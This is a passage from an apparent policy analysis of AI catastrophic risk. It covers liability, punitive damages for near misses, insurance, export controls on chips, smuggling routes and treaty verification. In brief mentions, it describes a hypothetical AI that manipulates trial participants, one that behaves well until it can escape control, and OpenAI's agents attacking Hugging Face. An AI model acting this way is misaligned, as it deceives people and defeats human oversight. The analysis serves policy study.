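| $50 billion | $50 million | $50 million | $25 million |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $100 million | $50 million |
| $13 trillion | $13 billion | $100 million | $50 million |

Once the damage passes $100 billion, the developer has no financial reason to prevent more. In the $1 trillion case, a containment system that halved the risk for $200 million a year would spare the public $500 million of expected harm, but would save the company only $50 million. Lawyers use the term "judgment-proof" for a company that could not pay for the harm it caused. Some developers are worth far more than $100 billion on paper, but much of that value is expected future profit, which might vanish after a disaster.

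Causation would also be hard to prove. If a group released an engineered virus, investigators might never learn that the group had used AI. The group might also have consulted several models, including some it had downloaded and run on its own computers, where no developer keeps a record. Each developer would argue that the group could have succeeded without its model.

Courts also usually act after the damage is done. A judge can sometimes order a company to stop a dangerous activity. California is asking for such an order against OpenAI, but it sued only after the attack on Hugging Face. If a catastrophe killed everyone or destroyed the legal system, nobody could sue. Weil accepts in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in scenarios where compensation would not be feasible.

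### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes collecting the money early, from developers whose systems cause smaller harms that could easily have been much worse. The court would award the victims ordinary compensation, then add punitive damages scaled to the uninsurable risk the developer took.

He gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects and sue. Neither the developer nor the drug company wanted the system to deceive anyone. This system happened to reveal the problem in a drug trial, but a more calculating one might have behaved well until it could escape human control.

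Suppose, hypothetically, that a near miss causes $20 million in injuries, and experts persuade the court that deploying the system carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $13 million a death, the loss would be $13 trillion, so the expected harm was $1.3 billion. An award of that size would be too small, because most risky decisions never lead to a lawsuit. If only one such decision in ten produced a provable near miss, the award would have to be $13 billion. A developer deciding whether to deploy the system would then face a 10 per cent chance of paying $13 billion, an expected payment of $1.3 billion, which equals the expected harm.

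More generally, if *N* near misses occur for every catastrophe, and the catastrophe would cost *L*, each award should be *L*/*N*. If the developer and its insurers can pay at most *M*, the method works only for catastrophes that cost up to *N* × *M*. Weil compares 1,000 near misses per catastrophe with ten. If *M* is $100 billion, the method would cover losses of up to $100 trillion in the first case and $1 trillion in the second. Where near misses are rare, he accepts that governments may need to approve models in advance, as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs.

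The law is a serious obstacle to using punitive damages this way, which Trout (2024) argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* would be unprecedented and might be unconstitutional. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. In the drug trial, the formula requires $13 billion, which is 650 times the compensation. An award of nine times the compensation would be $180 million, or 1.4 per cent of what the formula requires. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and a developer's conduct may have been neither.

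Trout also doubts that courts could identify small harms that reliably signal large risks, or estimate those risks consistently. The same uncertainty that makes a risk tax hard to set could lead two juries to awards that differ by a factor of ten. Unlike a tax official, a jury would have a real failure to examine. But Trout suspects that companies facing such unpredictable awards might consider good lawyers a better investment than safety measures.

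Developers might also learn to prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe, perhaps by training a model never to lie to patients but leaving its tendency to escape intact. Weil conceded this danger in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He wants the size of an award to depend heavily on whether preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. The rule is sensible, but it would require the court to answer another difficult scientific question.

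Weil's plan gets some support from the events of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents in which their models misbehaved. Near misses involving loss of control therefore seem fairly common. The plan suits biological weapons less well, because a group that tried and failed to make a virus would keep quiet about it, and there might be no injured person to bring a lawsuit.

### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

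Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, and the required amount would rise with a model's dangerous abilities, according to the notice of a talk he gave at Harvard (2026). Insurance gives victims a second source of compensation. It also gives the insurer a reason to inspect the developer, charge less for good security or refuse cover without it. However, an insured company has less to lose from an accident, a problem economists call moral hazard.

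In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurers can reduce harm if the benefits of their inspections outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. He works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the paper. He finds insurance most promising for catastrophes that hurt third parties, because ordinary market pressure does little to prevent them. He recommends requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks only, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together. He would forbid a developer to rely on an insurer that it alone owns, because it would then be covering its losses with its own money.

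American nuclear power has worked under compulsory insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The current arrangement has three stages:

1. The operator of each large nuclear plant buys $500 million of liability cover from a pool of private insurers.
2. If the damage exceeds that, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in yearly instalments. With 94 reactors, this layer comes to about $15.6 billion.
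3. The industry's liability ends at a total of roughly $16 billion. Above that, Congress has undertaken to do whatever is necessary to compensate the public, which could mean using taxpayers' money or charging the industry more. It would have to pass a law first.

The cover extends to suppliers and anyone else who might be liable, so victims do not have to work out which company was at fault. After a severe accident, operators also give up most of their defences. In 1957, private insurers would offer only $60 million, and the government promised another $500 million. Congress began to replace that promise with the operators' pool in 1975. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 cost insurers about $71 million, well within the first layer, and no accident has drawn on the second.

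The nuclear industry's insurance pool gives plant operators a stake in one another's safety. After Three Mile Island, operators set up an institute that inspects plants, and its ratings affect what each plant pays for property insurance. This is good evidence that insurance can support safety, but not that insurers can replace a regulator, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was licensing and inspecting the same plants throughout.

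Five AI developers could match the $16 billion nuclear pool if each promised about $3.1 billion, which is about 17 days of Anthropic's revenue at its latest rate. But $16 billion would cover only 1.6 per cent of a $1 trillion disaster.

Weil rejects a cap on AI developers' liability, because a developer would have no reason to prevent damage beyond it. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposed that developers alone be liable, without proof of fault, up to a cap. He argued that a cap lets insurers offer cover and that bankruptcy limits what a company pays anyway. The 2011 Fukushima disaster supports his second point. Japanese law does not cap a nuclear operator's liability, but the plant's owner could not pay for the damage and the state had to rescue it. A cap set near the most that developers and insurers can pay would therefore weaken deterrence very little,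 while a much lower one would subsidise developers.

Trout would have the government insure losses above the cap and charge a fee for each large training run. The fees in the early nuclear scheme depended only on a plant's maximum power, so running a plant carefully didn't lower its fee. His AI fee would depend on the risk as estimated in regular surveys of experts, who would be paid in a way designed to reward honest answers. It would be close to a risk tax, but with the rate set differently. Trout accepts that the survey method needs more testing and that a government couldn't pay for human extinction either.

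### Will insurers cover AI catastrophes now?

Insurers set prices from past losses, and there are no past AI catastrophes. They also rely on accidents happening separately, but a flaw in one widely used model could harm thousands of policyholders on the same day.

Insurers appear wary of AI risks. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle large claims. A $300 million policy would pay 0.03 per cent of a $1 trillion loss. A month later the newspaper reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional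 exclusions for generative AI.

Specialist firms have begun to sell AI insurance, mostly to businesses that worry about a product's ordinary mistakes. These are modest losses that happen one at a time, and there is very little sign of a market for insuring catastrophes. If Congress now required each developer to carry $100 billion of insurance, probably none could buy it, and the rule would amount to a ban. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share the largest losses. AI insurers might need similar help. They would also need people who can test frontier models, and would have to recruit them from the same small pool as regulators and auditors.

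### The liability rule in the SAFE draft

The SAFE AI Act draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, a regime that Hashim and colleagues call ambitious. The July attack seems clearly covered, because OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack anyone and Hugging Face was a third party. Misuse is less clear, because if a model helped a terrorist make a virus, the developer could argue that the model did what its user intended. The rule would therefore cover loss of control more easily than biological weapons, unless Congress defined "unintended" by what the developer wanted.

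Other proposals differ on whether reasonable care is a defence. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc adds that a developer would be liable even if it had taken reasonable care. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy is closer to negligence, because it would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that both developers and operators of AI agents would face criminal and civil liability for hacking under the bill.

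The SAFE sponsors call their bill a floor in the statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, so states could go further. In July the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model state bill that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm. According to the institute's summary, victims could bring class actions, and developers could not force them into private arbitration or use contracts to shift the cost to someone else. These rules would help victims win, but a bankrupt developer would have no more money to pay them.

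MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that some state bills would protect companies from liability if they follow recognised risk-management practices. In 2024, Anthropic similarly told California's legislators that developers should be liable for a catastrophe if their safety plans had fallen short of best practice. Weil replied that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe, so best practice may not be enough. In its blueprint, OpenAI rejected a blanket exemption of this kind. Khan, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, thought liability could attach real consequences to breaching the blueprint's other duties, but found it the hardest part to turn into a workable standard.

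Three other writers on AI law, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, see liability as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that only liability makes developers bear the cost of the risks they create. His argument is strong for harms that a company can pay for. For an engineered pandemic, the gap-filler view seems right, since a regulator might stop the model's release, while a court would probably get involved too late. Liability could still fill a gap in the meantime, because most of the SAFE draft would not take effect for 18 months. The liability rule needs no new staff, and Congress could apply it from the day the president signed the bill.

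## Who would enforce limits across borders?

A California court can make OpenAI pay for damage, and Congress can order a developer in San Francisco to hold back a model. Neither has much power over a developer in Shenzhen, yet a virus designed with a Chinese model would be as deadly in Ohio as one designed with an American model. American controls on chip exports are the main limit on frontier AI that already works across borders, so their record is the best available guide to how a wider limit might fare.

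### The chip controls and the people who enforce them

Since 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who gets one and keeps the Entity List of foreign companies that face special restrictions. It is also responsible for both civil and criminal enforcement, according to Peters (2026), the assistant secretary who runs that work.

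BIS relaxed its rules for certain advanced chips in January 2026. It had presumed it would refuse licences, but now judges each application on its merits if the exporter meets security, testing and production criteria, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026). The conditions include a cap on shipments to China of half the equivalent shipments to American users, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The seller must also find out who will use the chips and keep unauthorised outsiders from using them remotely. The institute expected these checks to be very difficult inside China, where a buyer can move chips after import or hide behind a shell company.

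BIS has few people for this work. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the enforcement unit had 299 positions, $122 million a year and 25 officials overseas, and was "spread too thin" (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* counts only 247 staff, so some of those positions may be vacant, and finds export control officers in just nine places abroad. The unit also polices exports of many other goods, including those bound for Russia. Kessler said it should be "orders of magnitude larger", but the administration's 2027 request for 669 positions and $301 million would only slightly more than double the number of positions.

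Export control penalties are much heavier than those in the state AI laws. Kessler reported that BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, and that Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over illegal shipments of chip-making equipment. But CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) notes that the government has cut back its training and outreach for exporters, who are the first people able to spot a suspicious order.

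Other parts of the bureau's work have slowed. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that BIS had added no company to the Entity List between October 2025 and late July 2026, after adding 465 entries in 2023. The average licence application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. BIS had also suspended a rule against companies on the list buying through firms they partly own. Warren is a leading opponent of the administration, but she took many of her figures from the bureau's own reports and notices.

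### How the chips get through

At a Senate hearing on 3 December, the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, named three ways around the controls: smuggling, intermediaries in third countries, and remote access (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

A typical smuggler orders servers for a company in Southeast Asia, then sends them on to China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced other chips through universities and companies with obscure owners. Some buyers may not have needed to smuggle, because the FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, described a loophole that let the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms buy chips. The Commerce Department's guidance on the loophole allowed firms that had already bought controlled hardware without a licence to keep running it until further notice.

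Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (a unit of computing power based on Nvidia's H100 chip) into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Trade records are consistent with smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Customs statistics rarely match exactly, but a sixfold gap is hard to explain by accounting differences.

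Chinese developers can also rent chips that never enter China. BIS used to hold that renting out computing power was not an export, but it changed its position with a rule on 16 November. A seller now needs a licence for chips it knows will go to a data centre that will provide a large amount of computing power to a company with headquarters or a parent in China or another listed country (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for chip sales to five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

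The threshold for remote access is equivalent to about 760 H100s. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of its peak, a customer just below the threshold would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which California's SB 53 applies. A run of 10^24 operations would take about 38 days. The rule could therefore stop a Chinese company from renting enough computing power to train a frontier model, but it would still allow the training of smaller models, and it also depends on what the seller knows.

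### Nvidia, Megaspeed and the December hearings

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, bought Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia. American investigators suspect it of diverting chips to China, which it denies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December he told senators that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China. He also said Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of the chips in its data centres, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

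Huang still maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law, and said its site visits had found nothing to support the allegations against Megaspeed. But in a closed interview two days earlier, he could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026) reported that the two House panels counted 138 answers of "I do not recall". A bureau with 25 officials overseas is unlikely to know where Nvidia's chips are if Nvidia itself doesn't.

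The House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority summarised an interview with Nvidia's general counsel in *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). Teter told the panels that he ordered a block on sales to Megaspeed in October 2025, although Nvidia has dated the block to June. Nvidia later blocked companies linked to a former Megaspeed executive, but Teter indicated that it may not have told the manufacturers that put its chips into servers and sell them in Southeast Asia. Those manufacturers could have kept supplying the companies without knowing that anything was wrong.

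Teter also described how BIS drafted the conditions for selling H200 chips to China. Kessler sent him a draft in early 2026, and Teter passed it to Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, which suggested edits. Although regulators often consult the companies they regulate, these buyers helped write checks that existed because the government did not trust them.

Both parties in Congress now want to know why the government didn't act sooner on alleged AI chip smuggling. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. Nvidia says Megaspeed was never on the Entity List and that Commerce never sent an "is-informed" letter about it. Commerce sent Anthropic such a letter three days after Fable 5 went on sale. The same legal tool was available in both cases, so senior officials were probably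 less willing to use it against Megaspeed. In *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (CBS News, 2026), former officials said the department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

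The chairmen of the two House panels want an export-control law by the end of the year. The House Select Committee on the CCP favours three bills. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require licences to export advanced chips to countries of concern, the SCALE Act would tie exports to what China can make for itself, and the Remote Access Security Act would give BIS firmer authority over rented computing. None of these measures would by itself increase the number of inspectors in Malaysia.

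The controls have still hindered Chinese developers, who have had to pay smugglers, rent chips abroad or use less efficient ones. Amodei credits the controls with much of America's lead in AI. But they only limit who gets the chips. An American developer can buy as many as it can afford and train any model it likes, so limiting dangerous models requires a different policy.

### Four designs for wider limits

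Amodei wants his coalition of democracies to share chips, coordinate safety rules, deny chips and chip-making equipment to adversaries, defend each other, and refuse to use AI for repression. He would admit less friendly countries once they met the coalition's standards, and he hopes the whole world would eventually join. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, so enforcement would fall to existing national offices such as BIS.

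One precedent is CoCom, an informal committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated limits on exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. It had no treaty or inspectors, and each member enforced the rules itself. In the 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. A coalition on AI would have the same weakness, because one member's lapse could let chips through despite the others' controls. But it would benefit from having the most important suppliers in a few friendly places. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and most of those chips come from Taiwan.

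In *Governance of Superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed a global agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It could inspect any AI project above a certain level of computing power or ability, require audits and restrict deployment. Under the IAEA's system, a state declares its nuclear material, inspectors count it, and cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved it between visits. If the count doesn't match the declaration, the agency's board can report the state to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto. An AI agency that relied on the Council therefore could not force the United States or China, the two leading AI powers, to comply.

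Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, want to stop the most advanced work altogether. They believe that AI far more capable than humans would probably escape control and might kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would work roughly like this:

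1. Members ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model.
2. Developers declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations in advance, and inspectors monitor them.
3. Owners register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it to a monitored site.
4. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to those sites.
5. Members also ban research that would make training much more efficient or help people evade the inspections.
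6. If a country seems to be building superintelligence anyway, the others can respond with measures that go as far as sabotage or force.

The limit on unregistered clusters is well chosen. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so someone with a small cluster at home could not easily break the ban. People could keep using today's models. But developers would have to give up the work their businesses depend on, and the MIRI researchers accept that governments do not yet have the political will for the ban.

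In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubted that states would wait for a treaty. They argued that a country close to a decisive lead in AI would threaten its rivals' survival, and that the rivals would sabotage it first. The rivals could start by spying, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil training runs, then attack power supplies, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. If every government expects this, none has much reason to seek a decisive lead. The three called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

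This kind of deterrence requires no new institution, but it requires one country to know what another is doing. Even OpenAI failed to notice in July that it had lost control of its own agents. A foreign spy agency would have to understand a secret project better than that, and distinguish an attempt at superintelligence from an ordinary new product. A mistake could start a war. The effects of sabotage may also be temporary. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and went on to build many more. Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed safeguards such as agreeing in advance how each side would escalate and building data centres away from cities.

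| Question | Amodei's coalition | Agency like the IAEA | MIRI's draft treaty | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | National export and AI offices; no central body | A new international agency | A new technical body, with national regulators | Spy agencies and armed forces |
| Under what legal power? | Each member's own laws | A treaty | A treaty, with matching national laws | None; an armed attack would normally break the UN Charter |
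| With what money and staff? | Existing budgets | Members' contributions; the IAEA has roughly 2,500 staff | Members' contributions; no tested estimate | Existing military and intelligence budgets |
| With what information? | Export records and shared intelligence | Declarations, audits and inspections | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews and intelligence | Spying |
| With what penalty? | Loss of chips and other benefits | Referral to the Security Council | Steps up to sabotage or force | Damage to the project |
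| Who checks the body that acts? | National courts and parliaments | A board of member states | Member states | Nobody, except through fear of retaliation |

The two treaties would also need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, so 34 senators could block either one.

### What an inspector could verify

Chip production is the easiest part to check. The most advanced factories are few and cost tens of billions of dollars, and only three companies make nearly all the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at the factories could count the chips and record their serial numbers. China is expanding its own production, so the count would be complete only if Chinese factories let inspectors in too.

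Checking where a chip has gone is harder but possible. A trusted server could send the chip a coded message and use the delay before its reply to limit how far away it could be. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. A smuggler could unplug the chip, but it would then fail to reply, and an inspector would know to ask to see it. The method works only for chips with the necessary software or hardware, so it would miss many that smugglers have already moved.

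Power use can reveal a very large training run. In the table, each H100 is assumed to perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and need about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Size of training run | H100s needed to finish in a month | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations (MIRI's ceiling) | About 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts |
| 10^25 operations (the EU's threshold for systemic risk) | About 10,000 | 14 megawatts |
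| 10^26 operations (California's threshold) | About 100,000 | 140 megawatts |

Power records and satellite images could help enforce a limit near today's frontier, because a site that draws 140 megawatts uses as much electricity as more than 100,000 American homes and its cooling equipment would be visible from above. Enforcing MIRI's much lower ceiling would depend almost entirely on tracking chips, because a site that draws 1.4 megawatts could be mistaken for a hospital. Newer chips use less power for the same work, which makes small sites even harder to find.

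Satellites cannot show what a data centre is computing, so an inspector has to go inside to check a declared training run. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of each run, and inspectors would test whether the snapshots matched the record, partly by repeating short stretches of the training.

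Inspectors would need to examine only a small sample of chips. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them, or 1 per cent, for a banned run. If inspectors pick *n* chips at random, the chance of finding at least one of those 1,000 is about 1 − 0.99^*n*. A sample of 300 chips gives a 95 per cent chance. The calculation assumes that the snapshots are genuine, which requires chips that their owners can't tamper with.

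Random sampling doesn't help with undeclared chips. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China is 290,000, enough for 290 clusters that could each reach MIRI's ceiling in a month. China now has no duty to help America find chips that America didn't want it to have. A treaty would help somewhat, because China would have to declare the chips and would risk its own benefits from the deal by hiding them. But the estimates range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and an inspector who started with that much doubt could not tell an honest declaration from one that left out half a million chips.

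Research is even harder to inspect than hardware. The computing ceiling, like the growth limits in the SAFE draft, would have to keep falling as methods improved, unless the ban on research held. A few people with laptops could break that ban, and in the United States a law against publishing such research would face a serious First Amendment challenge. No one can recall the weights of models that anyone can download, either. Inspectors might find a large training run that uses those weights, but not a terrorist group running a copy on its own computers.

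Governments would also resist visits to military data centres. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere on another member's territory. No member used that right in the treaty's first 25 years, probably because each feared being inspected in return.

### Koonin's case against regulating development

Steven Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, thinks these difficulties defeat any attempt to limit frontier AI worldwide. Koonin is a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former under secretary for science in the US Department of Energy. He accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, but his three-part argument concerns the development of more capable models.

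He argues that inspectors can monitor nuclear programmes because enriching uranium requires large plants and rare materials that satellites and sensors can detect. Biological weapons are harder to find, although a DNA supplier can still spot a dangerous order. AI is the hardest to monitor, because a data centre that trains a language model looks like one that runs advertising or weather forecasts, and anyone can copy the finished model in seconds. He writes that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice".

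Self-interest is another obstacle. Koonin writes of past agreements that "nations comply when compliance is cheap and defect when it is not". Governments signed a series of climate agreements and kept missing their targets. The temptation to cheat would be greater with AI because it offers military power as well as wealth. Authoritarian states could cheat in secret while democracies kept their promises in public view, and a treaty would then hold back only the more trustworthy side.

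His third point is that AI has far more peaceful uses than nuclear weapons do. Doctors, farmers and software companies would press their governments to abandon a limit, even if the treaty survived.

Koonin's argument about verification is weaker at the frontier than below it. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours at the speed assumed above. At an illustrative $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million, and any cloud company would notice a customer spending that much. Koonin's example is a model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^24 operations and cost roughly $9 million. A medium-sized company could afford that, and DeepSeek's final run apparently cost even less. Inspectors could therefore detect the largest projects for the next few years, but Koonin is probably right that they could not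 stop everyone who follows a year or two behind.

A delay could still be useful. If other groups take two years to copy a dangerous ability, hospitals, water companies and vaccine makers have two years to prepare. Koonin wants governments to invest in that kind of defence, and a limit at the frontier would give them more time to do it.

Arms control also has a better record than his summary suggests. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them and let the IAEA verify that it had. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, partly through treaties that let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile bases. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors verified the destruction of more than 72,000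 tonnes of chemical agents, and the last declared stockpile had been destroyed by July 2023.

Arms control has also failed at times. Iraq hid a nuclear programme from the IAEA until it lost the 1991 Gulf War, after which the agency gained wider powers. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, and its forces used sarin again in 2017. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. The record supports Koonin's view that agreements without verification are worth little, but it also suggests that even imperfect inspections can greatly reduce a danger.

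The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is another example, besides the climate agreements, of how self-interest affects a treaty. It has phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed outside, so countries were better off joining. Amodei's coalition would use access to chips as a similar incentive. However, the protocol was easier to comply with because manufacturers had found substitutes for the chemicals, and nobody has a substitute for frontier AI.

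Whether self-interest leads a government to reject a limit depends on what it thinks it would gain without one. Koonin assumes that the leading country keeps its advantage. If the MIRI researchers are right, that country would lose control of its own system and everyone would die, so stopping would be in its interest even if it didn't trust its rivals. Governments generally don't believe this today. A few more escapes like the one in July might change some minds, particularly if one hit a military network.

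Koonin would still pursue narrow agreements on AI that designs biological or chemical weapons, on attacks against nuclear command systems, and on weapons with no meaningful human control, because countries would give up little by holding back in these areas and the harm would be severe. His model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which he calls "imperfect and partially violated, but not nothing". He also notes that his Hoover colleague Niall Ferguson wants something more ambitious, a rapid détente between the United States and China based on AI arms control.

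### Where diplomacy stands

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). His term ends on 31 December, so most of the work would fall to his successor, who can call meetings but can't require any state to accept inspectors.

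The UN has two bodies to build on. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to report on AI's capabilities and risks, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others meet once a year. Neither can demand information from a developer or set a binding limit. The panel could still help prepare a treaty by finding out which measurements American and Chinese scientists both trust.

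A smaller group signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries joined, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and it names no one to decide when testing is appropriate. The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. The alerts may be the most useful part, since a developer that hears a rival's AI has escaped can check its own systems the same day.

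The American government has been hostile to international control. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. The administration is also selling chips abroad partly to spread American technology, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's plan to use chips as a reward for safe behaviour.

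China says it wants global rules and prefers to make them through the UN. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, and the government published an action plan that called for shared safety standards. China also objects to export controls and to technology "monopolies", and it wants developing countries to have more access to AI. Its public proposals do not offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. A negotiator could test how serious China is by asking for a few reciprocal visits, perhaps to one civilian site in each country.

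The two governments have reached one narrow agreement. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is close to the kind of limit Koonin favours, and it requires both sides to give up very little. The agreement has no inspections, and neither country has explained how the other could detect a violation.
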